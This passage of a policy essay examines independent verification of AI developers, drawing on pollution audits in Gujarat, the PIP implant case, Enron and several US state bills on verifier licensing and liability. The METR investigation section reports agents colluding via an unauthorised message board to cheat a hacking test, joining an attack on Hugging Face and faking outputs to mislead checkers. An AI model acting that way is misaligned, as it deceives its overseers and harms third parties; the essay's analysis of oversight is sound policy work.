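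They also argue that tests of a model alone cannot show how it will affect people in a particular setting. A school considering an AI tutor needs to know whether the tutor makes mistakes with its pupils, whether disabled children can use it and whether teachers notice when it goes wrong. Kalkar and colleagues would have an IVO with expertise in education check this.

The case for starting with catastrophes is that lawsuits can handle many everyday injuries but work very badly for disasters that no company could pay for. Product checks also have a mixed record. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

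The two kinds of check compete for specialists less than the argument implies, because the people who can judge a reading tutor are usually not the people who can judge whether a model could help design a virus. Brundage and colleagues include self-harm and addiction to AI among the risks that frontier audits should cover, so a scheme aimed at the largest developers can also cover everyday injuries. In a Virginia study that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. By that standard, an IVO should examine frontier models for catastrophic risks, as well as products such as companion chatbots for teenagers, and leave buyers to assess most office software themselves.

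## What keeps a paid verifier honest

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier can replace a strict one with a lenient one, which gives the verifier a reason to overlook problems even if nobody asks it to. Competition among verifiers makes this worse if developers choose the most lenient one. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of an early version of SB 813, warned that rival certifiers might lower their standards to attract clients.

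Credit ratings are the best-known example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade securities built from mortgages. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank that could not get the top grade from one agency went to another, and investors who trusted the grades lost heavily when house prices fell. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

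A verifier also has a reputation to protect, because insurers and buyers will ignore certificates from a firm that passes everyone. But reputation only restrains verifiers if outsiders can tell which ones are lenient, and they usually can't see what a verifier overlooked.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original scheme, a factory hired and paid a private firm to measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year. The state recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile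 factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random to join the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
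- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter received 35,000 and the rest received 40,000.

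To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also had colleges repeat measurements at some of the other 240 factories, without telling the auditors that this might happen. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for smoke particles from boilers, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

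| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. This suggests that the incentives, rather than more honest firms, reduced the false reports.

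The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

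Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since honest reports mattered to the factories that expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

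Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The estimate of the average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and falls by almost half when the most extreme readings are capped. Two years may also be too short to show whether factories would eventually corrupt the people repeating the measurements. Even so, randomised tests of how to pay auditors are rare, and the changes had a very large effect on false reports. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice, and factories now pay a fixed price.

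### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers and few qualified verifiers. Random assignment would still remove the main reward for leniency, because a lenient verifier would be no more likely to get the same client again. But if there were only four verifiers, a developer would meet the same ones repeatedly and could reward them in other ways, such as with research grants or jobs. Conflict-of-interest rules also shrink the pool. If one of the four owned shares in the developer and two others advised it, only one would be eligible to verify it.

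An AI verifier may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, while a pollution auditor spends about a day at a factory on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A non-renewable three-year term would keep most of the benefit, since the verifier could not earn a second term by being lenient.

Repeat checks may be the most useful part to copy, because they work even with few verifiers. Becker's formula for fines shows how large the penalty for failing one must be. Suppose a verifier would gain $2 million in future work by overlooking a problem. If a second team rechecks 20% of findings and always catches overlooked problems, the verifier must stand to lose more than $2 million ÷ 0.2, or $10 million. A small organisation could not pay a fine that large, so most of the penalty would have to come from losing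 its licence, and with it all future income from verification.

A repeat check also needs a right answer to compare with. Two chemists who measure the same chimney should get similar results, but two competent teams could disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Accuracy bonuses therefore suit factual questions, such as whether a promised hacking test took place or how often a model succeeded at a fixed set of tasks. For harder questions, an overseer could test the verifier. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, where examiners may not know which cases are simulated. The overseer could give an AI verifier a model with a planted dangerous behaviour. If the verifier missed it, its reassuring findings about other models would deserve less trust.

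The Gujarat results also show that honest verification has limited value without penalties. If the only consequence of failing an audit is a fine as small as those in the Illinois Act, a developer may change very little, as Gujarat's moderately polluting factories did.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to an estimated 300,000 women worldwide. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Under European rules, the implants needed approval from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government authorises to check medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

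TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design file and certified PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking the implants. It did not certify that any particular implant contained the right gel. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that period it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

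French health officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and a court sentenced Mas to four years in prison. Because PIP could not pay its victims, thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV Rheinland that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. The court left it to each country's law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate patients. Germany's Federal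 Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

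The case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient to keep a client, because an honest verifier that only read the paperwork and announced its visits would also have been easy to deceive. European law now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantity of material matches the number of devices made.

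An AI verifier could similarly compare a developer's claims about testing with its computing records. A hacking test with thousands of attempts uses a lot of computing time, which leaves traces in usage logs and internal accounts. If a developer claims to have run the test in March but its records show no matching computer use, the verifier has found a problem that a summary report would not reveal. A dishonest developer could forge those records too, but it would have to keep many separate systems consistent.

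### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts from investors and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other services. If a strict audit had offended Enron's managers, Andersen could have lost the income from those other services as well as its audit fee.

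Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former chairmen of the SEC, the federal securities regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

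Public oversight seems to have helped keep auditors honest. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Some governments blocked the PCAOB's inspectors and others let them in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

Many audits remain poor, however. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because inspectors concentrate on risky audits, and a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspections, which, like factory visits, reveal much less if the target knows about them in advance. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential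 lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

Kalkar and colleagues borrow heavily from this system. The public body overseeing AI verifiers would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that draw credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. A verifier with serious or repeated deficiencies would receive no new assignments while the body reviewed its licence.

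The rule against selling other services would affect some current arrangements. Accenture is one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but the two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. As with Andersen and Enron, a harsh finding could put the evaluator's other business at risk, though Accenture may well assess Anthropic honestly.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

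The best example of these pressures in AI comes from an investigator that accepted no fee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

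Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary with the same title that the team took no payment from OpenAI. But Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for running AI models. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

The credits paid for the analysis and were not a profit for METR, so they gave it little reason to be lenient in this case. But a non-profit that cannot easily raise $400,000 for each inquiry depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer could offer less next time to an investigator that had embarrassed it.

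A related model may also have the same blind spots as the agents it examines. Some of the agents had tried to mislead anyone checking their work, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked outputs, although the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. More independent funding would not solve this. Investigators would need to read a sample of transcripts themselves and repeat the analysis with another company's model.

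The agreed scope may have restricted the investigation more than the credits did. The team's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May. An honest investigator working within those limits could still never examine the questions that mattered most to a court. Greenblatt listed the exclusions openly, so readers can at least see what nobody outside OpenAI had checked.

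Personal ties can also influence a verifier with no financial conflict, and they are common in such a small field. Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results are partly reassuring, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But an evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for months will form closer ties than a pollution auditor who visits for a day, and may hope to work for the developer later.

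Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. The last rule would make it hard to hire experts while most of them work for the developers. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would exclude fewer experts. Sarbanes–Oxley similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year.

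### Central funds and assigned verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for verification without choosing their verifiers. The law would require developers to pay a fee into a central fund, and an independent administrator would select and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would bid by submitting evaluation plans, and a committee would compare their skills and conflicts of interest before considering price. A developer could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

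The administrator would pay verifiers as they completed each stage, whatever they found. Verifiers would not earn more for finding more failures, since that would encourage them to exaggerate. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto. Such a reserve could have paid for METR's $400,000 of computing.

A committee can match a verifier's skills to the job better than a lottery can, but developers can lobby a committee. As a compromise, the committee could decide which verifiers are qualified and then draw one at random. If only one qualifies, a random draw doesn't protect against lobbying, so part of the fund should help new verifiers enter the field. Kalkar and colleagues include training and grants for this purpose.

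The fee has to be compulsory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of work by its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money. The PCAOB's funding is more secure because the law requires thousands of companies to contribute. An AI fund with only five or six large contributors would be more vulnerable to lobbying, although the companies could afford the fees. A fee of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold where most of Illinois's duties begin, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

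Under a simpler model in Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial company and appoint the reviewer, while the company pays. A state with a similar power could use it when it doubted a developer's own auditor, without creating a fund for every routine check. Illinois has adopted neither approach. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its Act requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier developers, but each developer still hires its own auditor.

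### Revoking a lax verifier's licence

Ball would let developers choose their own verifier but tries to make lenient ones unattractive. A government body could revoke a negligent verifier's licence, and every developer that verifier had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits over misuse. If companies A and B both choose the most lenient verifier and one of B's models causes a major harm, A could lose its protection too. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier that attracts reckless clients.

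How well this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and the legal protection is worth $500 million. The developer will avoid the lenient verifier only if using it adds more than 4 percentage points to the yearly risk of losing the protection. If the government acts only after a disaster, and disasters are rare, the added risk will be far lower. Regular repeat checks could raise it enough to matter, because they would expose poor work before anyone was hurt.

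Revocation becomes harder as a verifier gains clients. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument" and wants governments to use it only for serious misconduct. Even then, a government might hesitate if revocation would remove protection from half the industry, including developers that had done nothing wrong. This happened with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, leaving four large firms. When prosecutors investigated KPMG in 2005 over illegal tax shelters, they accepted a $456 million settlement instead of bringing the firm to trial. Many observers thought they feared losing another auditor.

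Smaller sanctions would make the threat more believable. A government could fine a verifier, suspend it from taking new clients or order another verifier to repeat its work. If it revoked the licence, it could give innocent clients a few months to pass a new check. This grace period would weaken the incentive that Ball wants, but it would make officials more willing to act. The law would also have to specify whether clients lost protection for injuries that happened before the revocation.

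The version of SB 813 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April 2025 shows that such a scheme can easily neglect oversight of its certifiers. However badly a certifier behaved, the only punishment was to lose its designation. The Attorney General had to consider a certifier's independence from the industry, but the certifier would audit that independence itself. The bill's author agreed to add conflict-of-interest rules, and the legislature later replaced much of the scheme.

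### Whether verifiers should be open to suit

A verifier that can be sued has a financial reason to be careful, and victims can seek compensation from it if the developer is bankrupt. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act would give licensed IVOs immunity from suit except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would owe nothing. The women with PIP implants would probably have lost their case under such a rule, because the Paris court found negligence, not deliberate wrongdoing.

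Existing American law gives verifiers less protection, at least when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped and fell in new shoes with *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. The hospital in the earlier example would have a harder case, because it never saw the office assistant's certificate and may have suffered only a financial loss. Courts have long worried about such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to a lender they had not dealt with. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

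The best argument for immunity is that unlimited liability could leave nobody willing to verify AI. A non-profit that earns $2 million from an evaluation cannot risk a $2 billion claim. Credit rating agencies faced a similar problem in July 2010, when Congress exposed them to the same liability as other experts whose opinions appear in the documents used to sell securities. The agencies refused to let sellers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some securities, so sales of those securities stalled, and within days the SEC waived the requirement.

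Liability could also distort the findings. A verifier that owes damages for passing a dangerous model, but not for failing a safe one, will fail too many safe models. It could also limit its liability by promising to check less, as TÜV Rheinland's defence shows. A verifier with no general duty to read a manufacturer's invoices is hard to blame for missing what they would have revealed.

Full immunity goes further than these problems require, because it covers two different kinds of lawsuit. A developer might sue over an unfavourable report to silence the verifier or drain its funds. Verifiers need strong protection from such suits, since the threat of one could make them lenient. A victim might instead sue because the verifier passed a dangerous product without checking it properly. Immunity from the victim's claim protects verifiers who do poor work and doesn't help any verifier resist pressure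 from developers.

A better rule would protect verifiers from developers' suits over honest findings but let injured people sue for gross negligence, up to a fixed limit. Suppose thorough testing costs a verifier an extra $500,000 and reduces its chance of passing a model that later injures people by 2 percentage points. The testing would save the verifier money only if passing such a model would cost it more than $25 million. Few non-profits have that much, so the law would have to require insurance, which would give the insurer its own reason to check the verifier's methods.

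Courts would also need a way to recognise gross negligence in a field with few settled methods. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to file an evaluation plan before testing, which could help. If a verifier promised to examine the raw results of a hacking test and then accepted the developer's summary instead, a jury could see the failure without deciding how AI models should be tested.

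## What legal protection a verified developer should receive

Verification costs a developer money and gives outsiders access to its secrets. Most voluntary schemes therefore offer something in return, usually legal protection if the verified system later injures someone. A law can offer no protection, or it can go as far as blocking the lawsuit.

### One death under five rules

The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the difference with an example. A developer obtains a certificate for driving software and sells the software to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Suppose also that the developer had carelessly failed to test the software in heavy rain, and that it was raining heavily at the time. The pedestrian's family sues the developer and the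 fleet company.

| Protection | What the certificate does | Claim against the fleet company | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Blocks the suit | Fails | Fails |
| Affirmative defence | Defeats the claim if the defendant proves it held a valid certificate | Fails, unless the law has an exception for ignoring known faults | Fails |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Makes the court assume reasonable care until the family produces contrary evidence | Goes ahead, because the company knew of the faults | Goes ahead if the family can show that the rain test was missing |
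| Admissible evidence | Gives the jury one more fact to weigh | Strong | Arguable |
| No effect | Nothing, because the jury never hears of it | Strong | Slightly stronger |

Immunity can end a case before the family sees any internal documents. An affirmative defence defeats the claim only if the defendant proves a particular fact. In practice, the exceptions to the protection matter more than whether it is called an immunity or a defence. The fleet company did not intend to kill anyone, so an exception for intentional misconduct would not help the family, but an exception for recklessness probably would.

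A presumption that a verified developer took reasonable care may protect the developer much less than it seems to. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff already has to offer evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence would usually rebut the presumption. In a strict product liability claim, the presumption might not matter at all, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness.

Making a certificate admissible changes even less, because American courts generally already let a defendant show that it followed a recognised standard, though doing so does not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper*, which concerned tugs without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A jury could likewise find that a verifier's checklist was inadequate because it left out heavy rain.

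### Ball's safe harbour

Ball proposed the best-known version of strong protection in 2025. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would receive a safe harbour, which is legal protection for meeting stated conditions. Nobody could sue it in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

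The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence (extreme carelessness). The private body could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke the body's standards, and the commission could revoke the body's licence.

The safe harbour would also not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over an attack that began in OpenAI's testing. Nor would it block claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. Ball's proposal excludes self-driving cars, robots and drones because he thinks existing law handles them reasonably well, so the pedestrian's family would keep its claims.

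In the hospital's case, the outcome would depend on why the developer skipped the hacking test. If the developer told the certifier that the test had taken place, it would lose the safe harbour because of the deceit. If a manager forgot the test, that would probably be ordinary negligence, and the hospital would recover nothing from the developer. If the manager knew that an earlier version could break into networks, the hospital could argue gross negligence. The parties would then dispute the manager's knowledge and the quality of the developer's precautions, which is much of what they would have disputed without a safe harbour.

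The word "misuse" would also cause disputes. OpenAI says Adam Raine broke its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. If OpenAI had a certificate, it could argue that his death resulted from misuse, although Ball is mainly concerned with customers who harm third parties.

Ball argues that makers of general-purpose technologies should not answer for their customers' misuse. He also objects to how plaintiffs choose whom to sue. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. A certificate would let a developer know in advance which precautions were enough.

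Ball accepts that legislatures could offer less protection. One variation would limit the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. This would remove lawsuits for accidents that a developer could afford to pay for, which is where lawsuits work best. Ball also notes that the limit would be difficult to apply, because somebody would have to estimate the damage before any court had examined it.

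Another variation would replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims. Ball expects that some companies would then decline to join.

He would prefer a federal law, for good reason. A state's safe harbour may not protect a developer from suits in other states. A Florida court hearing a case about a shooting in Florida would normally apply Florida's tort law, even if the developer was certified in California.

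### SB 813 in 2025

California's SB 813 was the first serious attempt to enact such a scheme. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, though he says the views in it are his own. The committee noted that Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The March 2025 version was much more generous than Ball's proposal. It gave developers, deployers and users an affirmative defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage if the AI system was certified at the time of the injury. The defence was not limited to misuse, and the only exception was for intentional misconduct. The committee called this "near total immunity" and used the fleet example to show that the family would have nobody left to sue except perhaps the Attorney General, who had approved the certifier.

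The committee's best objection was that the fleet company would be legally safer if it didn't investigate its cars. If only intentional misconduct can make a company liable, an investigation may create the evidence that it knew about a danger. The committee also argued that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required, and that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex system. Unlike SB 1047, which would have set a minimum level of safety, SB 813 would in effect have set a maximum, the committee argued, because extra care would no longer reduce what a developer owed.

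The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary if the certifiers were good, because a developer that met a demanding standard could already tell a court so. If the certifiers were bad, they argued, the defence would harm victims by taking away their claims even though the standard the developer had met was inadequate.

Three advocacy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally shot down a passenger plane. In their example, the certified developer would have a defence even if it had recklessly cut corners, and even if the certifier had begun but not finished withdrawing the certificate. The groups thought the state should simply regulate AI like other dangerous products.

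Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up. A group of academics and civil society experts argued, in a letter the committee quoted, that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to government. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said it would improve safety without burying developers in "endless red tape". These arguments support using private experts, but they do not justify taking away an injured person's claim.

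Ball's paper adds the missing point that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. The committee suggested that a certificate might be reason enough, because it would earn the trust of customers and government buyers. The promise of legal protection did not win over the industry's trade groups either. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. Individual developers might still have joined, but the opposition suggests that legal protection was not the only thing companies cared about.

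In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that applied only to developers, so the fleet company would have lost its protection. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption", and the bill set no higher standard of proof. The family's evidence about the missing rain test would probably have been enough, so developers would have gained very little in an ordinary negligence case. The committee approved the bill 10–0, according to a Senate floor analysis.

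### What California enacted

The presumption was also gone by January 2026. The bill history on CalMatters shows that the next version created a state commission to designate IVOs and gave certified developers no protection in court. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a sentence making an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive. Before the final vote, the legislature dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

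*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating an IVO and the procedures for suspending one, so California has no designated IVOs yet.

The Act's text, as published by GovBuddy, gives a verified developer no immunity, defence or presumption. The sentence about audits covers any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system, so the fleet company could tell the jury about an audit. The family could answer that the company knew about the faults. The family could also tell the jury who had paid the auditor, since the Act lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, if the payment does not depend on the result.

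The sentence may be hard to apply because it covers an audit that follows "a standard identified under this chapter". In July, similar wording referred to safety standards that the commission would publish, but the final Act no longer requires anyone to publish them. It calls for the agency to identify existing standards when deciding who qualifies as an IVO, and to hold working groups on the subject. A court may have to decide which of those standards count. The auditor also does not have to be an IVO, so a developer may get the same help from an ordinary auditor that follows the right standard.

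The Act does not make a company liable "solely for failure to comply" with a standard. A plaintiff would still have to prove negligence or a defect in the usual way. This small protection applies to all developers, whether or not they hire a verifier.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed its verification pilot twice in 2026, so some accounts call it SB 5 and others HB 5222. The governor signed SB 5 on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). It became Public Act 26-15, with the pilot in section 33. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists HB 5222 as Public Act 26-100. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), HB 5222 replaces section 33 of SB 5 with "substantially similar provisions". HB 5222 is therefore the law to cite for the pilot.

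The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The pilot runs from July 2027 to 30 June 2030 and is voluntary for companies.

A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage. The harm must also involve a risk that the state approved the IVO to check. If the IVO had checked the driving software only for resistance to hackers, the fleet company could not use that result in a case about a pedestrian. The pilot also aims to prevent privacy harms, but a company could not use its verification in a suit only about privacy.

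In Connecticut enforcement cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, a company cannot introduce its verification as evidence, and verification creates no presumption or defence. Connecticut therefore uses the two weakest forms of protection, one for private suits and the other for state enforcement.

A company loses the benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The fleet company ignored serious faults, so it probably could not mention the certificate. But the judge might have to decide whether the company was reckless before the jury could hear about the certificate, even if recklessness was the main question in the trial.

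Under SB 5, the whole evidence rule "shall not apply" to a company that behaved in one of these ways. Read literally, that wording would also remove the ban on using verification against the attorney general, so a reckless company could use it that way but an honest one could not. The Connecticut General Assembly's own analysis more sensibly treats the exceptions as making the evidence inadmissible.

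Fathom, which supported the pilot, describes the evidence rule as a "meaningful market incentive" for companies to take part. CBIA, the state's main business group, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that the pilot lacked a "true legal safe harbor" and that companies could not use verification in state enforcement cases. CBIA is probably right that the benefit is small, because a company could often have introduced a relevant certificate as evidence without the new law, which mainly restricts when it may do so.

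Connecticut will at least collect evidence on whether this protection is enough. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and the criteria may include how many companies took part. Low participation would show that weak protection attracts few developers, but not whether stronger protection would have made anyone safer.

### Ohio's House Bill 628

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give verified companies much more protection. It would let the attorney general license IVOs and would create a "rebuttable presumption against liability" for verified systems. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission notes that the presumption covers deployers as well as developers. It applies only if the IVO verified the system for the type of risk that caused the injury and the verification was in force at the time.

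California's 2025 presumption would have given way to any good evidence of carelessness. In Ohio, the family would have to prove two things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The defendant did something on a list of serious failures. The list covers intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct, misleading the IVO, breaking a promise to it, failing to meet a condition of the verification, hiding newly discovered risks that the IVO required it to report, and ignoring a correction that the IVO had ordered.
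- That failure was a proximate cause of the injury.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the developer that forgot the rain test would owe the family nothing unless it had promised the IVO to run that test. This protection works like a strong affirmative defence, although the bill calls it a presumption.

The fleet company would face a greater risk of liability because it knew about serious faults. If the IVO's rules required it to report them and it did not, the family could use that failure against it. This is the best feature of Ohio's bill. Under California's first version, a company was safer if it did not investigate. Ohio's bill would at least punish a company for hiding what it had found, although this would not affect a company that never looked.

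The family could still lose under the higher standard of proof, even if the jury thought the company had probably hidden the faults. The family would also have to show, to the same standard, that hiding the faults caused the death. The company could reply that the IVO might have let the cars stay on the road even if it had known about the faults.

The hospital would face a similar problem even if the developer had promised its IVO to run the hacking test. A 60% chance that the test would have stopped the attack would probably not meet the clear and convincing evidence standard.

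The bill has made little progress. FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* records that a member introduced it in December 2025 and that the House sent it to a committee in February 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists hearings on 3 and 11 March, with testimony from Fathom at the second. Neither page shows a vote. The bill will expire unless the legislature passes it by the end of 2026.

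### When government approval blocks a lawsuit

American law already gives some companies strong protection after an outside check, but the checker is usually a federal agency. A federal statute can block tort claims through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because tort law is mostly state law.

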